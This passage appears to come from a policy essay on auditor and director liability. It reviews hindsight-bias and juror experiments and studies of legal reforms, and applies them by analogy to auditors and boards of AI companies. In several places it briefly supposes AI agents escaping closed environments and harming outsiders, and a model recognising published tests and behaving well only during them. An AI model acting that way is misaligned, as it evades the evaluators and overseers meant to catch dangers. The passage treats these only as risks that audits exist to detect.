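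These games are better evidence about incentives than about audits. A player increases effort by picking a more expensive option, and the rules determine how much it helps. An AI auditor who spends another month on site can't be sure the extra work will turn up anything.

### Judging a precaution after the flood

By the time a court decides whether someone was careful, something has already gone wrong. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a mistake psychologists call hindsight bias.

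Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight bias on judgments of negligence with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each student heard a 30-minute recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. Six witnesses discussed whether the city needed an operator there in winter, when ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause about $1 million of damage. Under Judge Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

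One group attended a planning hearing before anything had happened. The other students acted as jurors after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city decided. For some of these jurors, the judge added a warning about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

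| What the students knew | Students who favoured the operator or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| A flood had happened | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| A flood had happened, and the judge warned them about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most of the jurors thus blamed the city for a decision that three-quarters of the planners would have made themselves.

The judge's warning made almost no difference. Kamin and Rachlinski noted that participants in more successful experiments had to state reasons why events might have gone differently, whereas their own jurors only had to imagine it. Conklin (2022) tested another instruction to jurors in *I Knew It All Along* and called its effectiveness promising. A court might therefore be able to reduce the bias, but probably not with a standard reminder that hindsight is always 20/20.

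The drawbridge experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to trials. The students decided alone, without discussing the case as a jury would. Nobody told the jurors that the bakery had to prove its case, which may have made the difference between the groups larger. Many students chose probabilities close to the 10% threshold, so some may have decided who should win before they estimated the risk.

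The planners may instead have made the mistake. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that people may underestimate a danger that hasn't happened yet. A board that has never seen an AI agent escape could make the same error, and a jury that knew about an escape might then have a more realistic view of the risk.

A bad outcome can be legitimate evidence of carelessness. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider this systematically. Suppose half of AI auditors are careless and have a 5% chance of missing a serious flaw on any assignment, while the other half are thorough and have a 1% chance. If we know only that an auditor missed such a flaw, the chance that it was careless rises from 50% to 83%. But a jury that already knows how many transcripts the auditor read, and how it chose them, learns much less from the outcome.

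Kamin and Rachlinski expected hindsight bias to make people spend too much on precautions. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) used a mathematical model of auditors whose judges have this bias and found that the effect depends on how strong the bias is. If it is mild, auditors do too much work to meet the judge's inflated standard. If it is strong, they find that standard too expensive and choose the effort that minimises the total of their costs and expected damages, as they would under strict liability. When almost no auditor can meet the standard, careful work no longer protects auditors from paying damages, which is the main advantage a negligence rule offers them.

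### What jurors expect of an auditor

Earlier research showed that jurors judge financial audit firms too harshly when a fraud emerges after a clean opinion, according to the summary in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability* (Brown, Majors and Peecher, 2020).

*The effects of audit quality and consequence severity* (Kadous, 2000) found that the consequences of a failed audit can affect the standard of care that jurors apply to the auditor. In law, how careful an auditor should be depends partly on the harm it could have foreseen, but should not depend on the harm that happened to follow. Suppose two auditors do identical work on identical agents, but one agent escapes and crashes a test server while the other shuts down a hospital. If jurors demand more care from the second auditor, an auditor can't know in advance how much work will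 satisfy them.

Jurors may also object to methods that regulators permit, such as relying on a client's internal audit department. In *Does Susceptibility to the Numerosity Heuristic Impact Juror Assessments of Auditors' Liability?*, jurors thought a client with several locations was more likely to have errors in its accounts. They judged auditors more negligent for relying on internal audit when the client had several locations, but this reliance made no difference to their verdicts when the client had only one. The researchers warned that fear of lawsuits could lead auditors to repeat work that a competent internal team had already done.

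Repeating the company's work may sometimes be worthwhile for AI auditors. Many depend on the company's own logs and test results, and an auditor that checked those results independently might catch errors as well as impress a jury. But an auditor with only a few days on site would then have less time to look for dangers the company hadn't tested for.

### The auditor who looked and found nothing

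*Can Identifying and Investigating Fraud Risks Increase Auditors' Liability* (Reffett, 2007) describes two experiments on whether jurors penalise auditors for looking for fraud. Participants acted as individual jurors and decided whether an audit firm that had missed a major fraud should pay for the losses. In some versions of the case, the auditors had identified that fraud as a risk during planning, and in some of those they had also carried out procedures to look for it.

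Under certain conditions, jurors were more likely to hold auditors liable if the auditors had identified the risk. Investigating the risk could also count against auditors who had identified it. In the 2010 version of this research, auditors who identified and investigated the risk did worse than those who did neither.

Reffett's predictions came partly from norm theory, which concerns how people compare what happened with what could have happened. It is easier to imagine auditors finding a fraud they were already looking for than one that never occurred to them, so missing the first kind seems more blameworthy. In *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks*, Reffett (2014) later separated identifying a fraud risk from investigating it and found that each could increase findings of negligence by itself, apparently for different reasons.

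This is awkward for the law, which treats an auditor who notices a warning sign and ignores it as more culpable than one who follows it up. In Ultramares, the 1931 case about the rubber importer, the auditors faced liability because they had not investigated suspicious entries. But a risk that someone suggests in a planning meeting is much weaker evidence of fraud than a falsified ledger.

Each of Reffett's participants saw only one version of the case. If they had compared an auditor who had searched with one who hadn't, they might well have preferred the first. Real jurors also usually judge a single auditor, but a good defence lawyer would describe what a lazier auditor would have done.

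More importantly, every auditor in the experiments missed the fraud, whereas a real auditor who investigates may find it and avoid the lawsuit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI company's controls have a serious flaw. Suppose also that juries hold an auditor who misses the flaw liable 40% of the time if the auditor never tested for it and 60% of the time if the auditor did. These percentages are invented, but they are consistent with Reffett's finding that jurors are more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud they had investigated.

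An auditor who doesn't test has a 4% chance of being liable (40% of 10%). If it uses a test that catches 90% of flaws, its chance of missing one falls to 1% and its chance of being liable falls to 0.6% (60% of 1%). Testing is then much safer, even though the jury is more likely to hold an auditor liable for missing a flaw if it tested. But with a test that catches only 25% of flaws, the auditor has a 7.5% chance of missing one and a 4.5% chance of being liable, which is higher than if it hadn't tested. With these numbers, testing lowers the auditor's chance of being liable only if the test catches more than a third of flaws.

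Jurors' resentment of auditors who look for a problem and miss it could therefore do more damage in AI auditing than in financial auditing, at least while tests for rare or hidden behaviour remain unreliable. Auditors also have to pay for these tests, which gives them another reason not to run them.

Requiring auditors to search for risks limits this problem. *No Good Deed Goes Unpunished?* (Reffett, 2011) explains that an American auditing standard requires financial auditors to identify fraud risks when they plan an audit and to adjust their procedures accordingly. An auditor who openly skips this step gives the claimant an obvious breach to point to. AI auditors have no comparably detailed standard, so they are freer to leave a worrying possibility out of their plans.

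### Warnings in the report

An auditor can try to protect itself by telling readers about the limits of its work. *Mitigating the auditor's legal risk* tested, on 87 American judges, the effect of disclosing the materiality threshold, which is the size above which auditors think an error would matter to someone using the accounts. The judges considered cases in which the accounts turned out to contain errors totalling more or less than the disclosed threshold. The results suggested that changing the standard report could reduce an auditor's perceived liability, although the judges' existing attitudes towards accountants also mattered.

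An AI auditor might similarly state that its tests would probably detect an escape attempt that happens once in 100 runs, but not one that happens once in 10,000. If an agent with the rarer behaviour later escaped, the auditor could show that it had never claimed to rule this out.

Auditors of many American public companies must also describe "critical audit matters", the parts of an audit that required especially difficult judgments. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether these descriptions raise or lower auditors' liability. A description warns investors that a particular figure is uncertain, so jurors may think investors knowingly took a risk. But it also proves that the auditor knew where the difficulty was, which could provoke the reaction that Reffett found. The effect may depend on whether the description covers what later went wrong, and on whether jurors compare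 the auditor with one who gave no warning or with one who solved the problem.

Someone who never saw the report can't have accepted a risk it described. If an AI auditor warned a company that it couldn't test one route out of a closed environment, the company might have trouble blaming the auditor for an escape by that route. But a patient injured by the escaped agent received no warning, and her lawyer could use the auditor's warning to the company to show what the auditor knew.

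### Judges and other professionals

Most of these results come from students or from people playing jurors. This matters little for experiments about juries, since real jurors are rarely experts either. But Kamin and Rachlinski pointed out that most civil cases settle before trial, so lawyers and their clients decide most outcomes by estimating what a court would do.

Professional training doesn't seem to eliminate hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski cited studies that found it in surgeons and other doctors assessing medical cases. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found it in professional judges assessing negligence in a criminal case, though it described the earlier evidence on judges as sparse and inconsistent. Bigus and Georgiou mention an experiment in which judges showed the bias more often when finding facts than when ruling or sentencing. If a judge or arbitrator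 decided a company's dispute with its AI auditor, the result might therefore differ somewhat from a jury's, but hindsight bias would probably still affect it.

Expertise may help more in giving auditors credit for identifying a danger. *Do Professional Evaluators Give Auditors Credit for Accurate Fraud Risk Assessment?* notes that ordinary people don't seem to reward auditors for assessing a fraud risk accurately, but its experiment suggests that audit professionals may. A tribunal that included people who test AI models might similarly understand that an evaluator can competently investigate the right danger and still miss it.

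None of this establishes that auditors investigate less thoroughly because of how people will judge them. To do so, they would have to expect verdicts like those in the experiments and decide that avoiding such verdicts was worth a worse audit.

### A rule meant to encourage better methods

Kang, Piercey and Trotman (2020), in *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?*, studied how working auditors respond to legal protection. Auditors may stick to traditional procedures, even if a new one would work better, because a court or inspector might criticise an unfamiliar method. Some scholars have proposed an "audit judgment rule", modelled on the business judgment rule that protects directors. Under this rule, courts and inspectors could not second-guess a decision that an auditor had made rigorously and in good faith.

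Kang and colleagues asked audit managers and seniors, experienced staff below the rank of partner, to choose procedures with or without this rule. The rule made them less likely to choose innovative procedures, particularly when the risk in the audit was high, even though they believed those procedures were more effective. In a second experiment with experienced auditors, assurance from the firm's national office that the procedures were reasonable didn't solve the problem.

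This probably happened because the rule protected only auditors who could prove they had been rigorous. Traditional procedures are easier to defend because other auditors use them, so they became more appealing when the rule made auditors think about having to defend their work.

The result suggests that if a statutory safe harbour protected AI auditors who followed a "rigorous" method, they might all run the same published tests, even if they suspected that a new model could recognise those tests and behave well during them. A rule that protected auditors for trying new tests alongside the established ones might have a different effect, but Kang and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle that. The experiment also concerned auditors' choice of procedures in a hypothetical case, not how many hours they would work or whether they would report what they found.

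### Accountability for the process or the result

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews broader psychological research on when having to answer to other people reduces biases, makes them worse or has no effect. One important distinction is between process accountability, where people have to justify how they made a decision, and outcome accountability, where they answer for how it turned out.

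In laboratory experiments, process accountability usually produces better decisions. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes studies in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities more accurately and commit less to failing projects. Psychologists have suggested that people who will be judged on results feel more stress and think more rigidly, while those who know a defensible method will protect them can concentrate on the method.

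Negligence resembles process accountability because it depends on whether the auditor took reasonable care, and strict liability resembles outcome accountability. Hindsight bias makes the two rules more alike, since a jury that can't ignore the outcome judges the auditor partly on its luck. The psychological evidence therefore favours negligence less than it might seem to.

Patil and colleagues also doubted that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. Participants in most of the process experiments didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to think carefully and choose one they could defend to anyone. Employees usually know what their organisation considers good practice, and they can protect themselves by following it even when it is inadequate, much as the auditors in Kang and colleagues' study did.

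How people were questioned may also explain some of the difference. People under process accountability often expected an interview about their reasoning, which could feel like respectful interest, while people under outcome accountability sometimes only received bonuses for good results. A lawsuit is also an inquiry into someone's reasoning, but an adversarial one.

Outcome accountability worked better than process accountability in some experiments. It improved performance on tasks that required people to form an overall judgment instead of analysing each part separately. It also encouraged them to look for alternatives to a rule they had been given, which helps when the rule is poor. Searching a new AI model for dangers that are not on any checklist could be that sort of task. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022)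 described the research comparing the two kinds of accountability as scant and inconclusive.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-wrote both reviews, told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." In his view, accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience whom they respect and whose opinions they don't know, and when they don't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

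An AI auditor rarely works under those conditions. It usually knows what its client hopes to hear, and by the time anyone sues, it has a signed report to defend. A company could come closer to those conditions by having the auditor explain its methods, before reaching any conclusions, to outside experts whom neither of them chose. A board-level overseer could do the same before voting on a model's release. Legislators could require such reviews without changing how much the auditor or overseer would have to pay after an accident.

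## What happened to audits when auditors' liability changed

When a court or legislature makes auditors easier or harder to sue, researchers can study the effect on real audits by comparing those done before and after the change, or by comparing auditors who face the new rule with auditors who don't. Several American studies found that auditors gave fewer warnings about struggling companies after their liability fell. A large British study found no decline in audit quality after a reform protected partners' personal wealth, perhaps because the firms' money stayed at risk.

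### How researchers judge an audit

Outsiders can't see how many questions an audit firm's staff asked, so researchers look for signs of good or bad work in public records.

| Measure | What researchers infer from it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Going-concern warning (the auditor doubts that the company can stay in business for another year) | Willingness to report bad news | Whether the warning was justified, and how well the auditor checked healthy companies |
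| Abnormal accruals (recorded profit that isn't yet cash and that the company's sales and assets don't explain) | Tolerance of managers who inflate profits | Honest reasons for unusual accounts, such as rapid growth |
| Restatement (the company corrects accounts it has already published) | Failure to catch an error | Errors that nobody ever found |
| Audit fee | Amount of work | How much of the fee pays for expected damages instead of work |
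| Clients accepted or dropped | Appetite for risk | How well the auditor checked the clients it kept |

Accruals arise because companies record many sales before they receive the money. Managers who want to inflate profits can record sales too early or underestimate bad debts, and both increase accruals. To estimate what is normal, researchers often compare companies in the same industry using the Jones model:

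accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (property, plant and equipment)

Researchers divide every term by the company's total assets a year earlier to compare large companies with small ones. If the model predicts accruals of 2% of assets and a company reports 5%, its abnormal accruals are 3% of assets. But managers write the accounts, so a high figure reflects how aggressively they report as well as how much the auditor tolerates.

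Going-concern warnings are simpler but not very reliable. *There's No Place Like Home* notes that research has repeatedly found that auditors gave a warning before only about half of bankruptcies. An auditor also loses little future income by warning a client that is about to fail. OpenAI and Google can pay for audits for many years, so an AI auditor may find it harder to give them bad news.

### Weaker liability in the United States

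The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to sue auditors and spared most auditors from paying other defendants' shares of a loss. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, examined the last audit before bankruptcy at 383 listed companies that failed between 1991 and 1998. After controlling for size, financial stress, missed debt payments and reporting delays, they found that auditors were less likely to have given a going-concern warning after the Act. The drop appeared at companies with only mild signs of stress, where auditors had the most room for judgment. It occurred even though the Act had also turned the profession's rules on going-concern reporting into law, which might have been expected to produce more warnings.

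Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, found a similar drop among 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. The drop was especially large at the Big 6, the largest accounting firms of the time. Lee and Mande (2003), in *The Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, studied 2,600 companies for three years before and after the Act. They found that profit-increasing abnormal accruals rose among the Big 6's clients but not among smaller firms' clients. This pattern makes sense because investors have more reason to sue an auditor that can pay, so a reform that discourages lawsuits should matter most to the richest firms.

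But the Act applied to every listed company at once, so these studies have no group of auditors whose liability stayed the same. All the major American accounting firms also changed their legal form at around the same time to protect partners' personal wealth, as Lennox and Li (2012) point out in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*. The economy also went from a recession in the early 1990s to a boom later in the decade, and companies that fail in a boom may be harder to identify in advance.

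Two states provide a better test, because auditors elsewhere kept their old liability. In 1992, California's Supreme Court restricted outsiders' negligence claims against auditors in its *Bily* decision. New Jersey abandoned its unusually broad rule by statute in 1995. According to NJCPA's *The Privity Law*, the statute took effect immediately but covered only transactions from then on.

Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, compared companies in these states with companies elsewhere, before and after each change, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose auditors warned 60% of New Jersey's distressed companies before the new law and 45% afterwards, while the share elsewhere fell from 60% to 55%. Something other than the new law presumably caused the five-point drop elsewhere, so the researchers would attribute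 only 10 points of New Jersey's 15-point drop to the law.

Those percentages are invented, but Anantharaman and colleagues did find that auditors became significantly less likely to give warnings in New Jersey and California than in the comparison states. They also found that auditors generally warned distressed clients more often in states with heavier liability. Another change in New Jersey or California at the same time could explain part of the result. The findings still support Justice Kennard's view that liability to outsiders affects how auditors behave, and neither side had this kind of evidence in Bily.

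The Supreme Court reduced auditors' liability again in January 2008. It held in Stoneridge that investors suing accountants or banks under section 10(b) must prove every element of fraud against them, not just that they took part in the company's scheme. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?* (2023) describes a study in which Anna Bergman Brown and three colleagues examined the ruling. They chose it because it changed auditors' legal risk without damaging their reputations, as an audit scandal would.

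After the ruling, the four largest firms became more likely to accept new clients with a high risk of lawsuits and less likely to drop existing ones. Auditors charged risky clients less and gave them fewer going-concern warnings. The 2008 financial crisis could explain the lower fees, since companies were cutting costs. It explains the drop in warnings less convincingly, because a crisis normally gives auditors more reason to doubt that a client will survive.

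Both sides of the debate about liability could cite this study. If it is right, lower liability made it easier for risky companies to hire the largest auditors but made those auditors less willing to report bad news about these companies.

### Protecting partners' personal wealth

Large accounting firms are usually partnerships. If a traditional partnership has $50 million and loses a $150 million lawsuit, the partners may have to pay the other $100 million out of their own houses and savings, even if most of them never worked for the client. Since 2001, British firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships. In such a firm, the firm could still lose its $50 million and the careless partner could still lose personal wealth, but the other partners' savings would be safe.

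The change in liability could make audits better or worse. Partners have less reason to check one another's work, because they can no longer lose their homes over a colleague's mistake. But they have more reason to do their own work well, because being careful now protects their savings.

Lennox and Li studied 95 British audit firms, which carried out 392,987 audits between 1999 and 2008. Of these firms, 38 became limited liability partnerships. As in the study of New Jersey and California, they compared how each firm changed after it switched with how firms that hadn't switched changed over the same period.

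Lennox and Li found no significant change in abnormal accruals or in how often auditors gave modified opinions, which include going-concern warnings and other reservations about the accounts. Fees rose by an estimated 1.2%, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1.5% to a rise of about 4%. The share prices of listed clients did not react significantly when their auditor switched, so investors apparently didn't expect worse audits.

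The firms did take on riskier work. Listed companies, whose accounts more people rely on, rose by 0.6 percentage points as a share of the firms' clients and by 2.7 points as a share of their fees. These increases are large relative to the averages before the switch, which were 1.6% of clients and 5.8% of fees.

Each firm chose whether to switch, and firms that expected their audits to stay good might have been more willing. Lennox and Li's method removes permanent differences between firms, but not differences in their plans. Britain also introduced independent inspections of major companies' audits during the same years. These mainly affected large firms, which were also the most likely to switch, so the inspections could have hidden a decline in audit quality.

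The reform also left everything partners had invested in their firms exposed to lawsuits. Just before the switch, those investments averaged about £340,000 to £520,000 per partner at Deloitte, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers. The reform therefore mattered mainly for judgments large enough to bankrupt a firm, and partners may have thought those too unlikely to worry about.

*Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism* (Firth and colleagues, 2012) compared audits in China from 2000 to 2004 by traditional partnerships and by limited companies, which protected owners' personal wealth even when the owners had been careless. The partnerships were more likely to give modified opinions.

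Insurance was less common in China than in richer countries, so partners there had more of their own money at risk. But Firth and colleagues' comparison is less convincing than Lennox and Li's because it doesn't follow the same firms as they change legal form. Cautious accountants might have preferred partnerships, or partnerships might have attracted different clients.

The owners of an AI auditor can usually protect their savings by running it as a company. The British evidence suggests that this may do little harm if the auditor has substantial assets, but it is less reassuring about an auditor with almost no assets.

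### Audits under stricter rules

Auditors face much stricter liability under section 11 when a company first offers shares to the public than for its later annual reports. *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) used this difference to compare audits before and after companies went public.

Venkataraman and colleagues found little evidence that auditors let managers inflate profits before selling shares, although managers have an obvious reason to do so. Accruals in the audited accounts were negative before the offering, which reduced reported profits, and were higher afterwards. Auditors also earned more for the offering, and a substantial part of the fee was associated with a measure of their exposure to liability under the Securities Act of 1933, which contains section 11.

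The main problem with this comparison is that going public changes more than auditors' liability. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be sued under Section 11, so they may insist on cautious accounts themselves. Accruals can also rise after the offering without any manipulation, if the company spends the money it raised on inventory or gives customers more time to pay. And auditors do extra work for an offering, so they would charge more for it even if nobody could sue them.

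Unlisted insurance companies provide a test outside federal securities law. An insurer's accounts include a reserve for claims it expects to pay, and setting it too low inflates profits. *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (2012) analysed 3,107 such reserves from 1993 to 2004 at insurers that each operated in a single state. It found evidence that auditors' behaviour depended on how easily outsiders could sue them in that state.

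Fox School of Business' *What happens when auditors are sued?* describes research by Barbara Su and colleagues, who found better audits in states where the law exposed auditors to more lawsuits. These auditors' clients also found it easier to borrow. This fits Laux and Newman's argument that liability can make a company more attractive to the people who finance it. But states with heavier liability also differ in many other ways, so comparing states gives weaker evidence than a change in one state's law would.

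A change in how courts divided blame between auditors and their clients also improved companies' accounts, even though it helped auditors. Under the traditional "audit interference rule", an auditor sued by its client for negligence could blame the client's own carelessness only if it had interfered with the audit. Some states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, so careless clients there bore more of their own losses.

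Fox School of Business' *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* summarises a study of these states by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues. Clients there paid higher audit fees and became less likely to restate their accounts. The researchers concluded that clients with more to lose had demanded better audits. Restatements could also have fallen because companies found fewer of their old errors, although the higher fees suggest that auditors did more work.

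The rule covered only lawsuits by clients and did not affect claims by investors, so the finding doesn't show that auditors' liability is unimportant. It does suggest that an AI company might pay for a more thorough audit if it couldn't pass its losses on to the auditor. A contract that limits what the company can recover from its auditor might therefore do less harm than a law that prevents injured strangers from suing either of them.

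### How often investors sued auditors

Most of these studies assume that a change in the law actually changed auditors' chance of paying. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, tested that assumption using federal class actions by shareholders from January 1996 to June 2016. Each year, shareholders filed an average of 223 of these lawsuits and named an average of 26 auditors in them. From 2012, they named an auditor in only 3% to 6% of each year's lawsuits. Courts dismissed a growing share of the main fraud claims against auditors throughout the period, and settlements peaked around 2000.

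Better audits could have caused the decline in lawsuits. To test this, Honigsberg and colleagues looked at companies whose restatements cut their reported profits by at least 10%, since those auditors had clearly missed serious errors. Shareholders became less likely to sue the auditor even in these cases, particularly after 2011.

In 2011, the Supreme Court held in Janus that only someone with "ultimate authority" over a statement can be liable for making it. Before then, federal courts in some western and southern states had let investors sue an auditor for substantially helping a client to mislead them. More than half of the lawsuits against auditors in those courts relied on this argument in the five years before Janus, and none did afterwards. Honigsberg and colleagues compared settlements and dismissals there with those in other courts and found strong evidence that Janus reduced auditors'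 exposure to liability.

They found much less evidence of an effect from Tellabs, a 2007 decision that set a national standard for how strongly investors must show scienter at the start of a case. Judges may have kept deciding cases much as before. Researchers could therefore wrongly conclude that auditors don't care about liability when the reform they studied barely changed it.

Proving scienter was already difficult. ZST Digital Networks reported a profit to American regulators and a loss to Chinese ones, and differences in accounting rules did not fully explain the gap. A court still found that investors had not adequately alleged that the company's auditor acted with scienter when it approved the American accounts. Nearly all lawsuits that survive a motion to dismiss settle, so an auditor's main aim is to win dismissal.

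Even if few lawsuits succeed, auditors may fear them. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American accounting firm, went bankrupt in 1990 because of lawsuits. In 2008 the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, estimated that lawsuits cost firms about 15% of their annual revenue. Honigsberg and colleagues' figures leave out regulators' penalties and claims in state courts, so they don't cover everything an auditor might have to pay.

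### Why the results differ

The American and British studies differed in the clients they covered as well as in the amount of money at risk. The American studies of warnings concentrated on distressed or bankrupt companies, where auditors face difficult decisions. About 97% of the British audits were of private companies, which pose less risk of a lawsuit. If auditors became 20 percentage points less likely to warn about the 2% of clients whose survival was most doubtful, the overall rate of warnings would fall by only 0.4 points, which a study of all clients could easily miss.

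Fewer warnings also don't necessarily mean worse audits. Suppose auditors issue warnings about 100 companies, of which 40 fail, and another 40 fail without a warning. After a reform, auditors issue warnings about only 60 companies, of which 32 fail, and another 48 fail without a warning. A researcher who looks only at bankruptcies will find that the share with a warning fell from 50% to 40%, but will miss that false alarms fell from 60 to 28. A false alarm can damage a healthy company by frightening its lenders, so some people might prefer the result after the reform.

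An auditor who fears lawsuits might warn more often without investigating more. The studies of warnings are therefore better evidence about whether auditors report bad news than about how hard they look for it. The research on accruals and restatements gives more direct evidence about diligence, but those measures partly reflect how managers behave. For AI, the most direct inference is that weaker liability could make an auditor less willing to report an uncertain danger, even if it runs the same tests.

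### Inspection and reputation

Lennox and Li suggest that British auditors may have stayed careful to protect their reputations. In 2006, Japan's financial regulator suspended most of the audit work of ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest accounting firms, for two months over its part in a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Investors rarely sued auditors in Japan, yet about a quarter of the firm's clients left. Some probably left because they needed an auditor during the suspension, so the damage to the firm's reputation may not explain all the departures.

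The American evidence on regulators is less encouraging. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC was less likely to impose harsher penalties on the largest accounting firms, and often charged individual partners instead of the firm. One interpretation is that the SEC's enforcement was fairly mild. Auditors tended to lose market share after private lawsuits, but Kedia and colleagues found no evidence that they lost any after SEC action.

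Clients might have left because the audit failures that led to private lawsuits were worse. But the lawsuits may also have damaged auditors' reputations by making their mistakes public. If so, a law that prevents lawsuits could weaken auditors' incentive to protect their reputations, which would make reputation a poor substitute for liability.

Regulators can inspect audits whether or not anyone sues. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and its inspectors review samples of auditors' work on listed companies. Honigsberg and colleagues cite research that found more conservative accounts after the 2002 law. However, the same law restricted auditors' consulting work and increased penalties for white-collar crime, so the change can't be attributed to inspections alone. Inspections had been running for several years before the Stoneridge ruling, yet auditors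 gave risky clients fewer warnings after it. If the ruling caused that drop, inspections hadn't fully replaced liability.

AI auditors don't yet face comparable public inspections. California's power to remove auditors from its registry could become a serious threat, but only once registration becomes compulsory in 2029.

Some AI auditors, such as METR and Apollo Research, have reputations to protect because they publish findings that other researchers can criticise. But if a commercial auditor that reports only to a company's board misses a danger, outsiders may never learn that it was involved. The managers who influence whether it gets more work may also value speed and discretion over thoroughness.

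AI companies' own liability could make up for some of this. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives the company a reason to want its next serious flaw found early, much as the end of the audit interference rule gave careless clients a reason to pay for better audits. But that incentive is weaker if managers expect to profit from a launch before any harm occurs, or if the damages would be more than the company could pay.

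It will also be harder to tell whether AI audits are getting worse. Researchers who study financial audits can find bankruptcies, restatements and auditors' opinions in public records. To study AI audits, researchers would need to compare the flaws an auditor reported with the incidents that followed. California won't collect auditors' reports, so if a legislature capped AI auditors' liability, researchers might have no way to find out how the cap affected audit quality.

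## What happened to boards when directors' liability changed

Outside directors of public companies almost never pay damages from their own money, even when shareholders win a large settlement. A change in the law may therefore affect them mainly by changing what they fear. When personal liability began to seem much more real to directors in India and China, some resigned, while others attended more meetings or voted against management more often.

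### How often directors pay

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, looked for every case between 1980 and 2005 in which an outside director of an American public company had paid damages or legal fees out of pocket. Court records seldom show who funded a settlement, so they also interviewed senior lawyers at 91 firms, as well as insurers and brokers. They found 13 cases, ten of them about failures of oversight. Investors filed 3,239 federal securities lawsuits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. Even if all 13 cases were among these lawsuits, outside directors would have paid in only 0.4% of them.

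Only one of the 13 cases, Smith v. Van Gorkom, followed a trial. Trans Union's directors lost, and their insurance covered only $10 million of the settlement. The family that controlled the buyer said that it had paid the rest and had asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. The chief executive gave the money for several directors who would have struggled to afford it.

The best-known exceptions came in 2005. WorldCom's 12 outside directors agreed to pay $24.75 million of their own money, about $2 million each. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million, plus $1.5 million to settle a Labor Department claim about employees' retirement savings. There was no evidence that any of them had knowingly taken part in their companies' frauds. The New York State pension fund, which led the WorldCom case, insisted on personal payments to send a message to every other board.

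Black and colleagues expected such payments to remain rare because each would require a "perfect storm" of conditions. The company must be bankrupt, and the likely damages must exceed its insurance. Investors must also have a strong claim, usually under section 11 of the Securities Act, against directors who are blameworthy and rich enough to be worth pursuing. An AI company could meet the first two conditions if one of its agents caused enough damage to bankrupt it.

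Directors without insurance can lose money even if they have a good defence. Ramtek, a computer graphics company in Silicon Valley, had not insured its directors, which was apparently common there in the 1980s. Two members of its audit committee paid $300,000 between them to settle, plus their legal fees, because winning at trial would have cost them more.

The interviews may have missed some early or confidential payments, and the count is now two decades old. Insurers also paid the Boeing directors' more recent settlement. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* found that directors rarely pay in other countries either, although their laws differ greatly.

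According to Black and colleagues, fear of liability has long been a leading reason candidates refuse board seats. Studies of how directors respond to a new law or judgment may therefore measure a change in their fears more than a change in what they are likely to pay.

### When liability fell

Since 2001, directors and officers of Nevada companies have generally owed damages to the company or its shareholders only for breaches of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust studied the effects. They found that companies lost value, restated their accounts more often and tied chief executives' pay less closely to performance, according to a summary by Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*

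The additional restatements suggest that misreporting increased, but this doesn't mean directors had become less careful, because managers prepare the accounts and the law protected them too. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen point out that the study can't separate directors from managers. The change in pay is more direct evidence of what directors did, because boards set the chief executive's pay. Companies also choose where to incorporate, so Nevada's law may have appealed most to managers who wanted looser supervision.

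In 1999, the federal appeals court for the western states made it much harder to bring securities class actions when it decided a case about the computer maker Silicon Graphics. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* (Masulis, Shen and Zou, 2019) used a difference-in-differences comparison to study the effects and found evidence that legal protection helped companies attract talented independent directors.

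That finding is about who joined boards, and able directors don't necessarily work hard once they have the job. The ruling also came during the technology boom, when a seat on a Californian board may have been unusually attractive for other reasons.

Liability can also affect how much risk a company takes. *中国特色证券特别代表人诉讼的溢出效应* (Li, Zhang and Shi, 2022), a study of Chinese boards, cites research in which companies responded to a greater risk of lawsuits by holding more cash and investing less. Lower liability might therefore encourage investment, which could benefit shareholders. But a company's value is a poor measure of how well an AI board supervises safety. If directors felt free to approve a launch sooner, the share price might rise while hospitals and other outsiders faced more danger.

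### Personal liability in India

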